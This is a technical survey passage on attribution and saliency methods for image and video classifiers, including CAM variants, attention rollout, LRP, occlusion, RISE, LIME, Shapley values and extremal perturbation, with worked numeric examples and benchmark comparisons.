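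HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying each cell's value by its own derivative, as *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes. Layer-CAM, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, does the same after setting negative derivatives to 0. If every derivative in the second channel is −1, the Layer-CAM map is [[0, 0], [4, 0]], and the strongest cell moves from top left to bottom left. The problem doesn't arise in a network built for CAM, because all the cells in a channel have the same derivative.

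Separate weights for each cell also make earlier layers usable, where the grid may have 28 × 28 or 56 × 56 cells. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much less specific to the class at earlier layers. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) credits Layer-CAM's cell-by-cell weights with solving this problem. But *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) reports that early layers also contain more noise. A finer Layer-CAM map is therefore not necessarily more accurate. The same paper reports that one weight per channel can also work at early layers if the method reduces the noise.

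### Attention rollout

A vision transformer doesn't shrink its grid in this way. ViT-B/16, a standard model, cuts the picture into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, turns each into a token and adds a class token, from which it calculates the class scores at the end. In each attention layer, token i receives a weighted average of vectors v_j, called values, from all the tokens:

o_i = Σ_j A_ij · v_j

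The attention weights A_ij are positive and add up to 1 for each receiving token. The layer adds o_i to what token i already contained. It runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that people often use attention weights as explanations because the weights directly represent how tokens interact. The simplest map shows the class token's weights in the last layer. By then, though, each patch's token contains information from other patches. Attention rollout follows this mixing through all the layers. It averages the heads, assumes that each token keeps half of its old content, and multiplies the layers together:

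R_l = ½ · (A_l + I) · R_(l−1), starting from R_0 = I

I is the identity matrix, which stands for the content that a token keeps. The map is the class token's row of the final matrix, arranged as a 14 × 14 grid.

An example with two patches and two layers shows the effect. Suppose that in the first layer patch 1 attends only to patch 2, while patch 2 and the class token attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token gives patch 1 a weight of 0.8 and patch 2 a weight of 0.2. Judging by the last layer alone, patch 1 seems to matter four times as much as patch 2. But after the first layer, patch 1's token is half patch 2. Rollout therefore gives patch 1 a score of ½ · 0.8 · ½ = 0.2 and patch 2 a higher score of ½ · 0.8 · ½ + ½ · 0.2 = 0.3.

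### Why attention weights need not show what drove the output

Rollout still leaves out the information that tokens pass on. An attention weight sets how much of a value vector the class token receives, but the vector may contain nothing that affects the class score. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show evidence against a class. They are also the same for every class, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gets the same rollout map for "cat" and "dog".

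Chefer, Gur and Wolf responded in 2021 by weighting attention with gradients. Lau, Huntly and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Pretrained Speech Models for Automatic Speech Assessment of Voice Disorders*, write out a later version of the method. In each layer, the software multiplies every attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to 0 and averages over the heads. With Ā for the result, it updates the relevance by

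R_l = R_(l−1) + Ā · R_(l−1)

Lau and colleagues call this attention rollout, so readers can't tell from the name alone which method produced a map. The original version used relevance from LRP in place of the raw attention weights. Xia, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that LRP needed too much computation for video clips, so they used the raw weights in *Emoception*.

The derivative adds information about the values that the attention weights lack. Since o_i is a weighted sum, the derivative of the class score with respect to A_ij is the dot product of v_j with the gradient at o_i, which measures how much the content of token j would raise the score. The same attention weights can therefore give different maps for different classes. Suppose the class token gives two patches weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the derivatives for "cat" are 0.1 and 5, the products are 0.09 and 0.5, so the second patch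 counts for more. If the derivatives for "dog" are 2 and −1, the products are 1.8 and −0.1. The method sets the negative product to 0, so only the first patch remains.

This answers the objection that attention ignores the class, but only partly answers the objection that attention may not show what drove the output. A map can be specific to a class and still mark the wrong patches, because a derivative describes small changes and the method discards negative products in every layer.

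### LRP for attention layers

LRP's basic rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum. An attention layer also multiplies attention weights by values. Both depend on the picture, and the rule doesn't specify how to divide relevance between them. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations had rules only for the attention blocks and skipped the layers between them.

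AttnLRP (2024) splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax by a linear approximation. A simpler rule treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values, so the layer becomes an ordinary weighted sum and the basic rule applies. In the cat example, the simpler rule gives the two patches 0.09 and 0.5, the same as gradient-weighted attention. The two methods give different results over many layers, because LRP keeps negative relevance and continues through every operation down to the pixels.

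Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that the value rule kept 0.82 of the relevance and the softmax approximation only 0.29. However, the softmax approximation localised objects better on ViT-B.

Normalisation layers cause a less visible problem. They rescale each token to a standard size, so doubling all the numbers in a token leaves the output unchanged. The slope in that direction is therefore 0, and gradient times input adds up to 0. LRP avoids this by treating the number the layer divides by as a constant. When Nishankar and colleagues ran AttnLRP without suitable rules on five newer transformers, the total relevance was 0 on four of them and 3.08 times the class score on the fifth. The maps still had their highest point on the object in 80% to 98% of pictures, so a reader could not have seen the problem by looking at them. The HiLRP rules did better, but the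 pixel scores still added up to only 0.13 to 0.77 times the class score.

### Which method researchers now prefer for transformers

Recent results favour methods that use gradients or relevance over attention rollout, but no method performs best on every test. Among methods that need little computation, Grad-CAM is the usual choice for locating an object. To apply it to a vision transformer, the software arranges the patch tokens as a grid and treats each number in a token as a channel. The software has to use the tokens from before the last attention step, because after that step only the class token affects the score.

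The *HiLRP* paper gives pointing scores, the share of pictures in which a map's highest point falls on the object, for two standard transformers:

| Method | Specific to a class | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | no | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | yes | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| AttnLRP | yes | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| HiLRP | yes | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |

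The full comparison used 100 pictures, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little. In the benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?*, by some of the same researchers, a random point scores about 0.61 because the boxes around the objects are large and central. Nishankar and colleagues also measured there, on 1,000 pictures, how much of each map's relevance fell within the object's exact outline. On ViT-B/16, the share was 56% for Grad-CAM, 30% for the plain gradient and 18% for a random map. The team recommends Grad-CAM as a default for vision transformers, except those with linear attention, a form that omits the softmax and needs less computation. On one of these, EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's pointing score was 0.55, below that of a random point.

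*HiLRP* attributes this failure to a missing final grid, but the benchmark found a 7 × 7 grid there and measured it to be unusually flat, because each cell contained information from the whole picture. The benchmark's explanation is better supported because it checked the grid directly.

All these scores measure localisation, and the benchmark's faithfulness test didn't distinguish between the methods. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) provides more direct evidence, using the same kind of faithfulness test as Gibaru and Nyiri but replacing the patches with zeros instead of blurring them. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, LRP 0.34, a method that combines attention with gradients 0.37, and the paper's own BiCAM 0.38. The gap between rollout and the other three is clearer than the order among those three.

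HiLRP's strongest result is on EfficientViT-B2, a model that uses linear attention. Its rankings of image regions had a correlation of 0.42 with estimated Shapley values, compared with 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On the two softmax transformers in the same test, the differences between HiLRP and Grad-CAM were within the noise.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found the opposite order on maps of defects in silicon wafers, with rollout beating Grad-CAM. In a test that deletes the top-ranked parts first, where a lower score is better, rollout scored 0.22 on a small vision transformer, while Grad-CAM scored 0.49 and a random map 0.48. Grad-CAM may have failed because of the set-up, since the patch tokens' gradients would have been 0 if the software took the tokens after the last attention step. But on photographs of defective products, rollout did worse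 than RISE, a method that hides random parts of the picture.

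## How are regions scored by hiding them?

Most masking methods need only a network's inputs and outputs, whereas Grad-CAM, LRP and the other methods described so far need access to its internals. Masking methods differ in which parts of the picture they hide together and in how they turn the results into a map.

### Sliding-window occlusion

The simplest method hides one region R at a time and records the drop in the score:

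s(R) = f(x) − f(x with R hidden)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) scored regions by moving a grey square across photographs. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face covered and the ball visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering the wheel affected the classifier's output most.

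For the two-pixel network with a baseline of 0, masking can produce only four inputs:

| Input | h1 | h2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), nothing hidden | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1), first pixel hidden | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 0), second pixel hidden | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 0), both hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding x1 lowers the class score from 2 to 1 and hiding x2 lowers it to 0, so the occlusion map is (1, 2). These values add up to 3, but the class score is 2. x2 alone produces a score of 1 and x1 alone produces 0, so the remaining 1 appears only when both pixels are visible. Occlusion adds that 1 in full to each pixel's value. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) shows that occlusion always assigns all of a joint effect to every part involved in it.

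The size of the hidden piece limits the map's resolution. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. A large square hides more evidence, but every pixel under it shares the resulting drop in the classifier's score, including pixels that had no effect. A small square may hide too little, because a good classifier can often use the surrounding pixels to compensate for a small gap.

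Smaller steps between positions require more model runs. A square 64 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 × 21 = 441 positions in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, and each position needs one run. Moving the square one pixel at a time takes 25,921 runs, and each run still hides an area of the same size. The same procedure works on sound, and in video the patch can follow a moving object, as in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022).

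### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once, at random. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that leave it visible. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells and keep each cell with probability p = ½.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, blending the edges, and shift it by a random number of pixels.
3. Multiply the picture by this mask, which turns the hidden parts black, and run the classifier.
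4. Repeat with N masks m_n and calculate S_i = (1 / (N·p)) · Σ_n f(x masked by m_n) · m_n,i.

The coarse grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable and avoids speckled masks, whose scattered small changes can disturb a classifier. But each cell is 32 pixels wide, so RISE maps small details poorly. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and some of the maps were still noisy. One of their clearer maps explains why ResNet-50 found a cow in a photograph of sheep: the map for "cow" marked the only black sheep.

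In the two-pixel network, the first pixel is visible when the output is 0 and when it is 2, so its score is the average, 1. The second is visible when the output is 1 and when it is 2, so its score is 1.5. A third pixel with no effect would score 0.75, the average of all four outputs. A positive RISE score therefore doesn't show that a pixel mattered. *BOREx* (Kikuchi, Uchida and colleagues) uses a correction by Hatakeyama and colleagues that subtracts the average output when the pixel is hidden. This changes the map to (0.5, 1.5) and gives the third pixel 0.

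### LIME

LIME also hides random combinations of regions, but it then fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They make masked copies with some superpixels greyed out and look for a weighted sum g that predicts the classifier's output for each copy:

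minimise Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where g(z) = w_0 + Σ_i w_i · z_i

Here z_i is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and the coefficients w_i form the map. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original. A limit on the number of non-zero coefficients, 10 in one of the paper's examples, keeps the explanation short.

The choice of π affects the scores. If all four versions of the two-pixel input have equal weight, the coefficients are (0.5, 1.5). If each hidden pixel halves a version's weight, they become (0.67, 1.67). Reducing the weight further for each hidden pixel moves the coefficients towards the occlusion scores of (1, 2), because versions with only one pixel hidden then influence the fit much more than the version with both hidden.

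A weighted sum can't represent joint effects, so the fit is seldom exact. With equal weights, it is off by 0.25 on each of the four outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring this error and showing it to the user. That seems a good habit, because the map looks the same whether the fit is good or bad. Some behaviour can't be explained with any choice of superpixels. For example, if a classifier labels pictures "retro" because of their sepia tone, no region is responsible.

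### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

A region's Shapley value is its average effect on the class score over every order of revealing the regions. In the two-pixel network, revealing x1 first adds 0 and then x2 adds 2. In the other order, x2 adds 1 and then x1 adds 1. The averages are 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2, which add up to the class score because the joint effect is now split equally.

For M regions, the same average can be written as a sum over all sets S that don't contain region i:

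φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S and i visible) − f(S visible)]

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, and missing regions must score 0. The scores must also be consistent, meaning that if the model changes so that a region's effect stays the same or grows, whichever other regions are visible, that region's score must not fall.

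This result depends on what "f with only S visible" means. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output over everything the hidden parts might contain, given the visible parts. In practice they often assume that the parts are independent, which is untrue of neighbouring regions in a photograph. The theorem also doesn't determine how to divide the picture into regions, so two different sets of Shapley values for one picture can both be correct.

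An exact calculation takes 2^M runs. That is 16,384 for 14 regions and about 563 trillion for the 49 cells of a 7 × 7 grid. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of masks. It fits LIME's weighted sum, but with the weights

π(z) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s))

where s is the number of visible regions and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite when everything or nothing is visible, so the fit must match those two outputs exactly. For the two-pixel network this requires w_1 + w_2 = 2, and the best fit to the other two outputs, 0 and 1, is again (0.5, 1.5).

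The weights are highest for masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything. With 50 regions, the masks that leave one region visible have a combined weight of 1, compared with 0.08 for those that leave 25 visible. Gaya-Morey and colleagues give the usual default as 2,048 runs plus one per region.

### Learned masks

Instead of averaging over many masks, the software can search for one good mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score:

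minimise λ · Σ_i (1 − m_i) + f(x masked by m)

A value of m_i = 1 keeps pixel i and 0 blurs it as much as possible. The first term penalises hidden area and the second a high score. A reversed version looks for the smallest region that can keep the score high. Both versions use gradients to adjust the mask, so they do need a backward pass.

A search this free can exploit the classifier's weaknesses. In one example, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network no longer recognised the picture. Fong and Vedaldi therefore learn a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values, penalise abrupt changes in it and shift it slightly at random during the 300-step search. They also tested another method's result by hand. That method had marked the rear bumper in a photograph of a truck, but hiding the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

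The result still depends on λ, which sets how much area is worth how much score, and no natural exchange rate exists between the two. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid this problem by fixing the area:

maximise f(x masked by m), where m keeps a fraction a of the picture

The method repeats the search with the area set to 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the picture, taking 1,600 steps each time, and reports the smallest area that reaches the original score. For a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole, so the rest was lowering the score.

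In the two-pixel network, a mask that keeps only one pixel should keep the second, because that gives a score of 1, while keeping the first gives 0. Neither pixel alone gives the full score of 2, but a soft mask can keep that score by dimming x1 from 3 to 1 and leaving x2 unchanged. At the dimmed input (1, 1), h2 is off and f is still 2, so two thirds of the first pixel's brightness was unnecessary.

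### How the answers compare with a backward pass

| Method | What the score measures | Result at (3, 1) | Model runs for one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | drop when only this region is missing | (1, 2) | 441 for a 64-pixel square with a step of 8 |
| RISE | average output when this region is visible | (1, 1.5) | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| LIME, equal weights | coefficient in the best-fitting weighted sum | (0.5, 1.5) | 1,000 by default |
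| Shapley values | average gain over all orders of revealing | (0.5, 1.5) | 2^M, or about 2,048 + M with KernelSHAP |
| Meaningful perturbation | membership of the smallest region that destroys the score | second pixel | 300, each with a backward pass |
| Extremal perturbation | membership of the best region of a given size | second pixel | 1,600 per size, each with a backward pass |

The gradient, gradient times input, LRP's basic rule and integrated gradients from (0, 0) all gave (0, 2). These methods use only inputs at which h2 is on, while occlusion also uses (0, 1), where h2 is off. The gradient correctly shows that making x1 slightly brighter doesn't change the score, and occlusion correctly shows that removing x1 halves it.

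The z+ rule, which follows the network's internal routes, gave (1.5, 0.5), which reverses the order that masking gave. Occlusion is the most direct way to find out whether the classifier would still answer "rooster" without the fence, because its score comes from hiding the fence and running the classifier again.

### What should replace the hidden part?

The result of the experiment depends on what replaces the fence. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a baseline has to be a possible input, so the network can't distinguish a missing pixel from one that actually has the baseline value. In the two-pixel network, changing the baseline from 0 to −1 changes the occlusion map from (1, 2) to (2, 4) and the Shapley values from (0.5, 1.5) to (0, 2).

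Each common choice has its own drawback:

- Black, grey and the average colour make regions of the same colour look irrelevant. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a superpixel that already has the replacement colour must score 0, since hiding it changes nothing.
- A patch of one colour can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a picture on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon.
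- Random noise destroys shapes, but *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) warns that noise and flat patches both add sharp detail that may be unlike the training data, and the classifier's output may then be arbitrary.
- Blur adds no sharp edges, but it leaves colours and large shapes in place. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that maps with a blurred baseline favour fine detail.
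- Inpainting produces the most natural picture, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* considers it the most promising option. However, if the software fills a gap in a dog's head with another ear, the score won't drop and the original ear will seem unimportant.

Averaging over several plausible replacements makes the scores depend less on any one of them, but it takes much more computation. Prediction difference analysis draws ten replacements for every patch from a statistical model of the surrounding pixels. Zhou and Kainz calculated that one picture needs 501,760 runs, which would take VGG-16 about 172 minutes on their graphics card.

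*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical images, defines two standards for a baseline. Basic missingness requires only that the classifier's output for the class be close to 0. Semantic missingness also requires the baseline to be a realistic image close to the original, such as the same scan with healthy tissue in place of the diseased part. Semantic missingness suits medicine better, since disease may appear as a subtle change in normal tissue, but it is harder to meet because someone has to produce the healthy version.

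Vision transformers make it possible to hide a region without replacing its pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) removes the region's tokens and runs the network on the rest, which keep their original positions. If the region's border crosses a token, the whole token is removed, so the network loses slightly more of the picture than intended. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked pictures that ResNet-50 assigned to wrong but plausible classes and that transformers classified correctly with the masked tokens removed. These are selected examples, so they don't establish how often this happens. Removing tokens also still gives a transformer trained only on complete pictures a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

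### When either of two objects would do

Hiding regions one at a time can miss redundant evidence, even with a perfect baseline. Suppose a classifier computes f = max(x1, x2), where each pixel is 1 if its goldfish is visible and 0 if it is hidden. When both fish are visible, the score is 1. Hiding either one leaves the score at 1, so the occlusion map is (0, 0), although the fish are the only evidence. The Shapley values are (½, ½), because they average over the orders in which the fish can be revealed, and each fish adds 1 when revealed first and 0 when revealed second.

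Kikuchi and colleagues found this effect in a photograph of several goldfish. The score dropped by almost the same amount wherever they placed the square, because no single square covered all the fish. They corrected the map by subtracting the score with the square hidden from the score with only the square visible. In the two-fish example, each fish gets 1 − 1 = 0 and a piece of background gets 0 − 1 = −1. The fish now stand out from the background, although their score is still 0.

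Photographs often contain more than one group of patches that is enough for a classifier to recognise them. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) defines a minimal sufficient explanation as a smallest set of patches that alone gives at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) searched for such sets in 5,000 ImageNet pictures, using a 7 × 7 grid. About 30% of the pictures had more than one such set, even when the sets could share at most one patch.

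Documents have the same problem when they repeat a fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) masked regions of long documents and checked whether a model still answered questions correctly. For 41–56% of the items whose key fact appeared more than once, the answer stayed correct when the annotated region was masked but became wrong when every copy was masked. Hiding only the annotated region would have made it look unnecessary in these cases.

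Researchers disagree about what a map should show when several regions are each enough for the classifier's output. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) built inputs with two patches, either of which was enough for the full output, and argued that a good map should mark both. Extremal perturbation usually marked only one. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) defends this behaviour in its own method, which may mark a single strawberry in a basketful because it looks for the smallest sufficient set of pixels. That defence holds as long as the reader knows what the mask means, but the picture doesn't show that the unmarked strawberries are also relevant, so a reader could wrongly dismiss them.

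### Reducing the number of runs

Some methods need fewer runs of the classifier because they choose masks more carefully. Kikuchi and colleagues use an existing map, such as one from RISE, as a first guess. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then estimates each pixel's score and how uncertain that estimate is. The method places the next square where the estimated score is large or uncertain.

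*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert, 2020) presents a way to reduce the random variation between estimates of Shapley values and to detect when they have settled, so the software can stop early. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) saves effort by fitting only the part of the function that changes sign when visible and hidden regions swap places, since the rest cancels out of the Shapley values. In the two-pixel network, the output is 2 higher with both pixels visible than with neither, and 1 lower with only x1 visible than with only x2 visible. The Shapley values of x1 and x2 must therefore add up to 2, with x1's value 1 lower than x2's, so they are again 0.5 and 1.5.

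*SurrogateSHAP* (2026) fits a more flexible model than a weighted sum. On artificial problems with ten parts and strong joint effects, its error after 512 runs was 0.010, against 0.085 for KernelSHAP. But ten parts have only 1,024 combinations, so 512 runs cover up to half of them. *ShapleyOG* (2026) tests its estimator on image classifiers, with each image divided into 14 or 16 regions. Some tests use 4,096 or 8,192 runs, which is also a large share of the possible masks.

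Finer maps remain slow to compute. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) divided a photograph of a brown bear into 247 regions and drew 50,000 samples. Collecting 1,000 samples took about an hour, so all 50,000 would take about two days. The calculation also recorded more than the Shapley values, which may account for part of the time.

The largest speedups come from doing some of the work inside a network. Zhou and Kainz made prediction difference analysis up to ten times faster by passing an average of the replacements through the layers instead of running each replacement separately. This is an approximation, because a ReLU's output for an average input can differ from the average of its outputs for the separate inputs. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) describes training a second network to predict the mask, so that each new picture needs only one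 forward pass. The map is then a prediction of what masking would find, and it can contain errors that only actual masking would reveal.

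## How is relevance spread over the frames of a video?

A video classifier can rely on evidence that no single frame contains. For example, a door opening and a door closing can produce the same frames in opposite orders. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) use the test dataset Something-Something v2, whose 174 classes describe what a hand does to an object. They note that one frame is usually not enough to recognise the class.

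Explaining each frame alone misses evidence that lies in the change between frames. Suppose x1 and x2 are the brightness of one spot in two successive frames, and a classifier detects brightening with f = ReLU(x2 − x1). For the clip (1, 3) the score is 2. The classifier needs two frames, so software that explains one frame at a time has to repeat each frame, which gives the clips (1, 1) and (3, 3). Both score 0, so there is no score to divide in either case. When the software explains the two original frames together, gradient times input assigns them relevances of −1 and 3, which add up to the score of 2.

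A backward pass can explain all the frames together without modification, because it reaches every pixel of every frame. If the method has the conservation property, a frame's pixel scores add up to that frame's share of the class score. But Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues point out in *SWAG-V* that pixel scores often have no continuity from one frame to the next, so the maps look like noise. Researchers have therefore tried scoring larger units that extend over several frames.

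### Feature maps with a time axis

Many video classifiers use 3D convolutions, whose filters cover several frames at once. Each channel then has a grid for every time step, and Grad-CAM works on these channels as it does on those of an image classifier. Stergiou and colleagues introduced Saliency Tubes in 2019. According to Li, Wang and colleagues in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (2020), this method instead takes its channel weights from the final classification layer, as CAM does. Hartley and colleagues could use Saliency Tubes on only one of their two networks, because it requires a single fully connected layer.

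3D networks usually reduce resolution in time as well as in space. Several common ones end in a grid of 7 × 7 cells with only two steps in time, so each step covers eight frames of a 16-frame clip. Li and colleagues left Grad-CAM and Saliency Tubes out of a test of timing on such a network because each method produced only two different maps for the 16 frames. In *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues used Grad-CAM on a grid of 4 × 4 cells with a single step in time. All 16 frames therefore shared one map, which could show roughly where in the picture the evidence lay but not in which frames.

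### Superpixels and tokens that span frames

SWAG-V keeps the fine detail of a backward pass and averages it over larger pieces. The software first computes a score for every pixel with guided backpropagation. It then groups the pixels of the whole clip into about 120 superpixels, each of which can extend over several frames, and gives every pixel the average score of its superpixel. In one version, two pixels are more likely to share a superpixel if they have similar colours, positions and gradients. The distance between them is

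D = √((d_c / w_c)² + (d_s / w_s)² + (d_g / w_g)²)

where d_c, d_s and d_g are the differences in colour, position and gradient. A smaller w makes its difference count for more. Hartley and colleagues chose w_c = 20 and w_g = 9, so the gradient has a strong influence on where the borders run.

The number of superpixels is a compromise between two tests, one that removes the top-ranked pixels first and one that restores them first. More superpixels improved the result of the first test, and fewer improved the second. Guided backpropagation was the best source of pixel scores in both tests, but Selvaraju and colleagues had found that its maps for "cat" and "dog" looked nearly identical. This is a greater weakness, because averaging over superpixels can't add information about the class. A superpixel that lasts the whole clip also has the same score in every frame.

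Some video transformers use tokens that span several frames. Xia and colleagues made maps for one that predicts whether a computer game player's excitement will rise, fall or stay the same, using 32 frames spread over six seconds of the game. Their gradient-weighted attention gives each token one score, and the software copies that score to every frame the token spans. If a monster appears only in the second of these frames, the map also marks its position in the first.

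They also average the attention weights and the derivatives over the heads before multiplying them, whereas the version Lau and colleagues describe multiplies first. The order can change the scores. Suppose two heads give a token attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, with derivatives of 0 and 2. Multiplying first gives products of 0 and 0.2, which average 0.1. Averaging first gives 0.5 and 1, whose product is 0.5, five times as high. Most of that higher score comes from the attention weight of a head that had no effect on the output.

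### One mask for the whole clip

Li and colleagues extended extremal perturbation, which searches for the best region of a given size, from images to video:

maximise f(X masked by M), where M keeps a fraction v of the whole clip

The limit applies to all frames together, so the search can keep a large part of one frame and nothing of another. This basic version is called EP-3D. Like other free searches for a mask, it can exploit weaknesses of the classifier, for instance by keeping scattered fragments that change from frame to frame.

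The full method of Li and colleagues, STEP, adds a term that favours compact shapes in space and time. The software slides an ellipsoid, 11 pixels wide and high and 7 frames long, through the mask. The term favours masks whose kept pixels fill the ellipsoid at a few positions over masks whose kept pixels are spread thinly across many. Li and colleagues also considered penalising differences between neighbouring frames, but that tends to make the mask the same in every frame, so it can't show how relevance changes over time.

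One test of timing used 100 clips of kitchen actions, each joined to background footage from just before or after the action. The measure was how often the highest-scoring frame fell within the action. The networks tested were R(2+1)D, a 3D convolutional network, and VGG16LSTM, which analyses each frame with an image network and passes the results through a recurrent network.

| Method | R(2+1)D | VGG16LSTM |
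|---|---|---|
| EP-3D | 34% | 31% |
| EP-3D with the mask blurred over time | 41% to 46% | 39% to 47% |
| STEP | 47% | 49% |
| Excitation backprop for recurrent networks | not applicable | 57% |

Smoothing over time clearly helps, but a plain blur works nearly as well as the special smoothing term. On the recurrent network, a backward pass designed for that architecture did better than either.

The masks also showed that, for clips in which the networks had to name an object, R(2+1)D needed an average of 6.4% of the clip to keep its original score, while VGG16LSTM needed 15.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that VGG16LSTM, the recurrent network, needs some of every frame because an almost completely blurred frame produces features close to zero.

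### Occluders that follow motion

A grey square at a fixed position may hide a skateboarder in one frame and the empty pavement in the next. Uchiyama and colleagues therefore move the square with the object. Their procedure uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves between two frames:

1. Place 196 points on the first frame, 8 pixels apart, and cover a square of 16 × 16 pixels around one of them.
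2. Move the point to the next frame by the optical flow and cover the square around its new position.
3. Continue to the end of the clip, or until the point leaves the picture.
4. Combine the resulting tube with a few others that move in a similar way, hide all of them and run the classifier.
5. Repeat for every point and average the masks, each weighted by the class score it left.

Two tubes count as similar if their movements point in similar directions throughout the clip, as measured by the cosine of the angle between their lists of movements. Grouping similar tubes can combine a person's head and legs into one occluder. But the measure ignores where the tubes are, so it can also combine two people who walk in step on opposite sides of the street.

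On clips from UCF101, a dataset of sports and other human actions, the flow-following occluder marked the person more often than a box that stayed in place. With R(2+1)D, the highest point of its relevance map fell on or very near the person in 78.5% of cases, compared with 72.0% for the box. It also scored higher than the box, 0.702 to 0.658, in a test that restored the top-ranked pixels first. In a test that removed those pixels first, the results depended on the network, and STEP did best on both networks.

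Gaya-Morey and colleagues object that optical flow fails at camera cuts and that no tube starts on an object that enters after the first frame. They add that the method can't compare one moment with another, because each tube runs through the whole clip. An occluder that lasts only a few frames can compare moments, but it doesn't follow a moving object. The choice depends on whether the reader wants to know which object mattered or which moment.

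### Six removal methods compared

In their study REVEX, Gaya-Morey and colleagues adapted six removal methods to video. For LIME and KernelSHAP, they only had to replace image superpixels with ones that extend through time. For RISE, they used a grid of 7 × 7 cells with four steps in time, and for occlusion, a box that moves through the frames as well as across them. The other two methods originally measured how a feature affects a model over a whole dataset. The researchers changed both to explain a single clip, one by hiding each superpixel in turn and the other by hiding everything except one superpixel at a time.

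The comparison between the new methods and existing ones used 30 clips from each of three datasets, all of which three networks had classified correctly. The table gives the results for one of the networks, TANet. The two middle columns give average scores as the software removes the top-ranked parts first or restores them first. The last column gives the share of 30 clips in which the point with the highest relevance fell within a box around the person.

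| Method | What each run hides | Removing (lower is better) | Restoring (higher is better) | Highest point on person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | about half of 200 superpixels | 0.17 | 0.77 | 33% |
| KernelSHAP | a varying number of superpixels | 0.22 | 0.72 | 37% |
| RISE | about half of 196 cells | 0.22 | 0.73 | 40% |
| Occlusion | one box | 0.38 | 0.59 | 40% |
| Leave one out | one superpixel | 0.31 | 0.64 | 27% |
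| Keep one | all but one superpixel | 0.43 | 0.53 | 33% |
| Flow-following occlusion | several tubes | 0.37 | 0.62 | 27% |
| Saliency Tubes | nothing | 0.22 | 0.72 | 30% |
| Grad-CAM | nothing | 0.32 | 0.64 | 13% |

LIME had the best removal and restoration scores on all three networks. It needed 1,000 runs of the classifier per clip, while Saliency Tubes came close to the best removal methods with a single run. But Saliency Tubes and Grad-CAM didn't work on the third network, a transformer. Gaya-Morey and colleagues think that keeping only one superpixel did badly because a clip with 199 of 200 regions blurred is unlike anything in the training data.

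The result of comparing flow-following with ordinary occlusion differed from Uchiyama's. Averaged over the three networks, the map's highest point fell on the person in 40.0% of cases for the ordinary box and 26.7% for the flow-following occluder. Each figure is based on only 90 maps, and the two teams used different networks. Uchiyama and colleagues also counted a near miss within 7 pixels as a hit.

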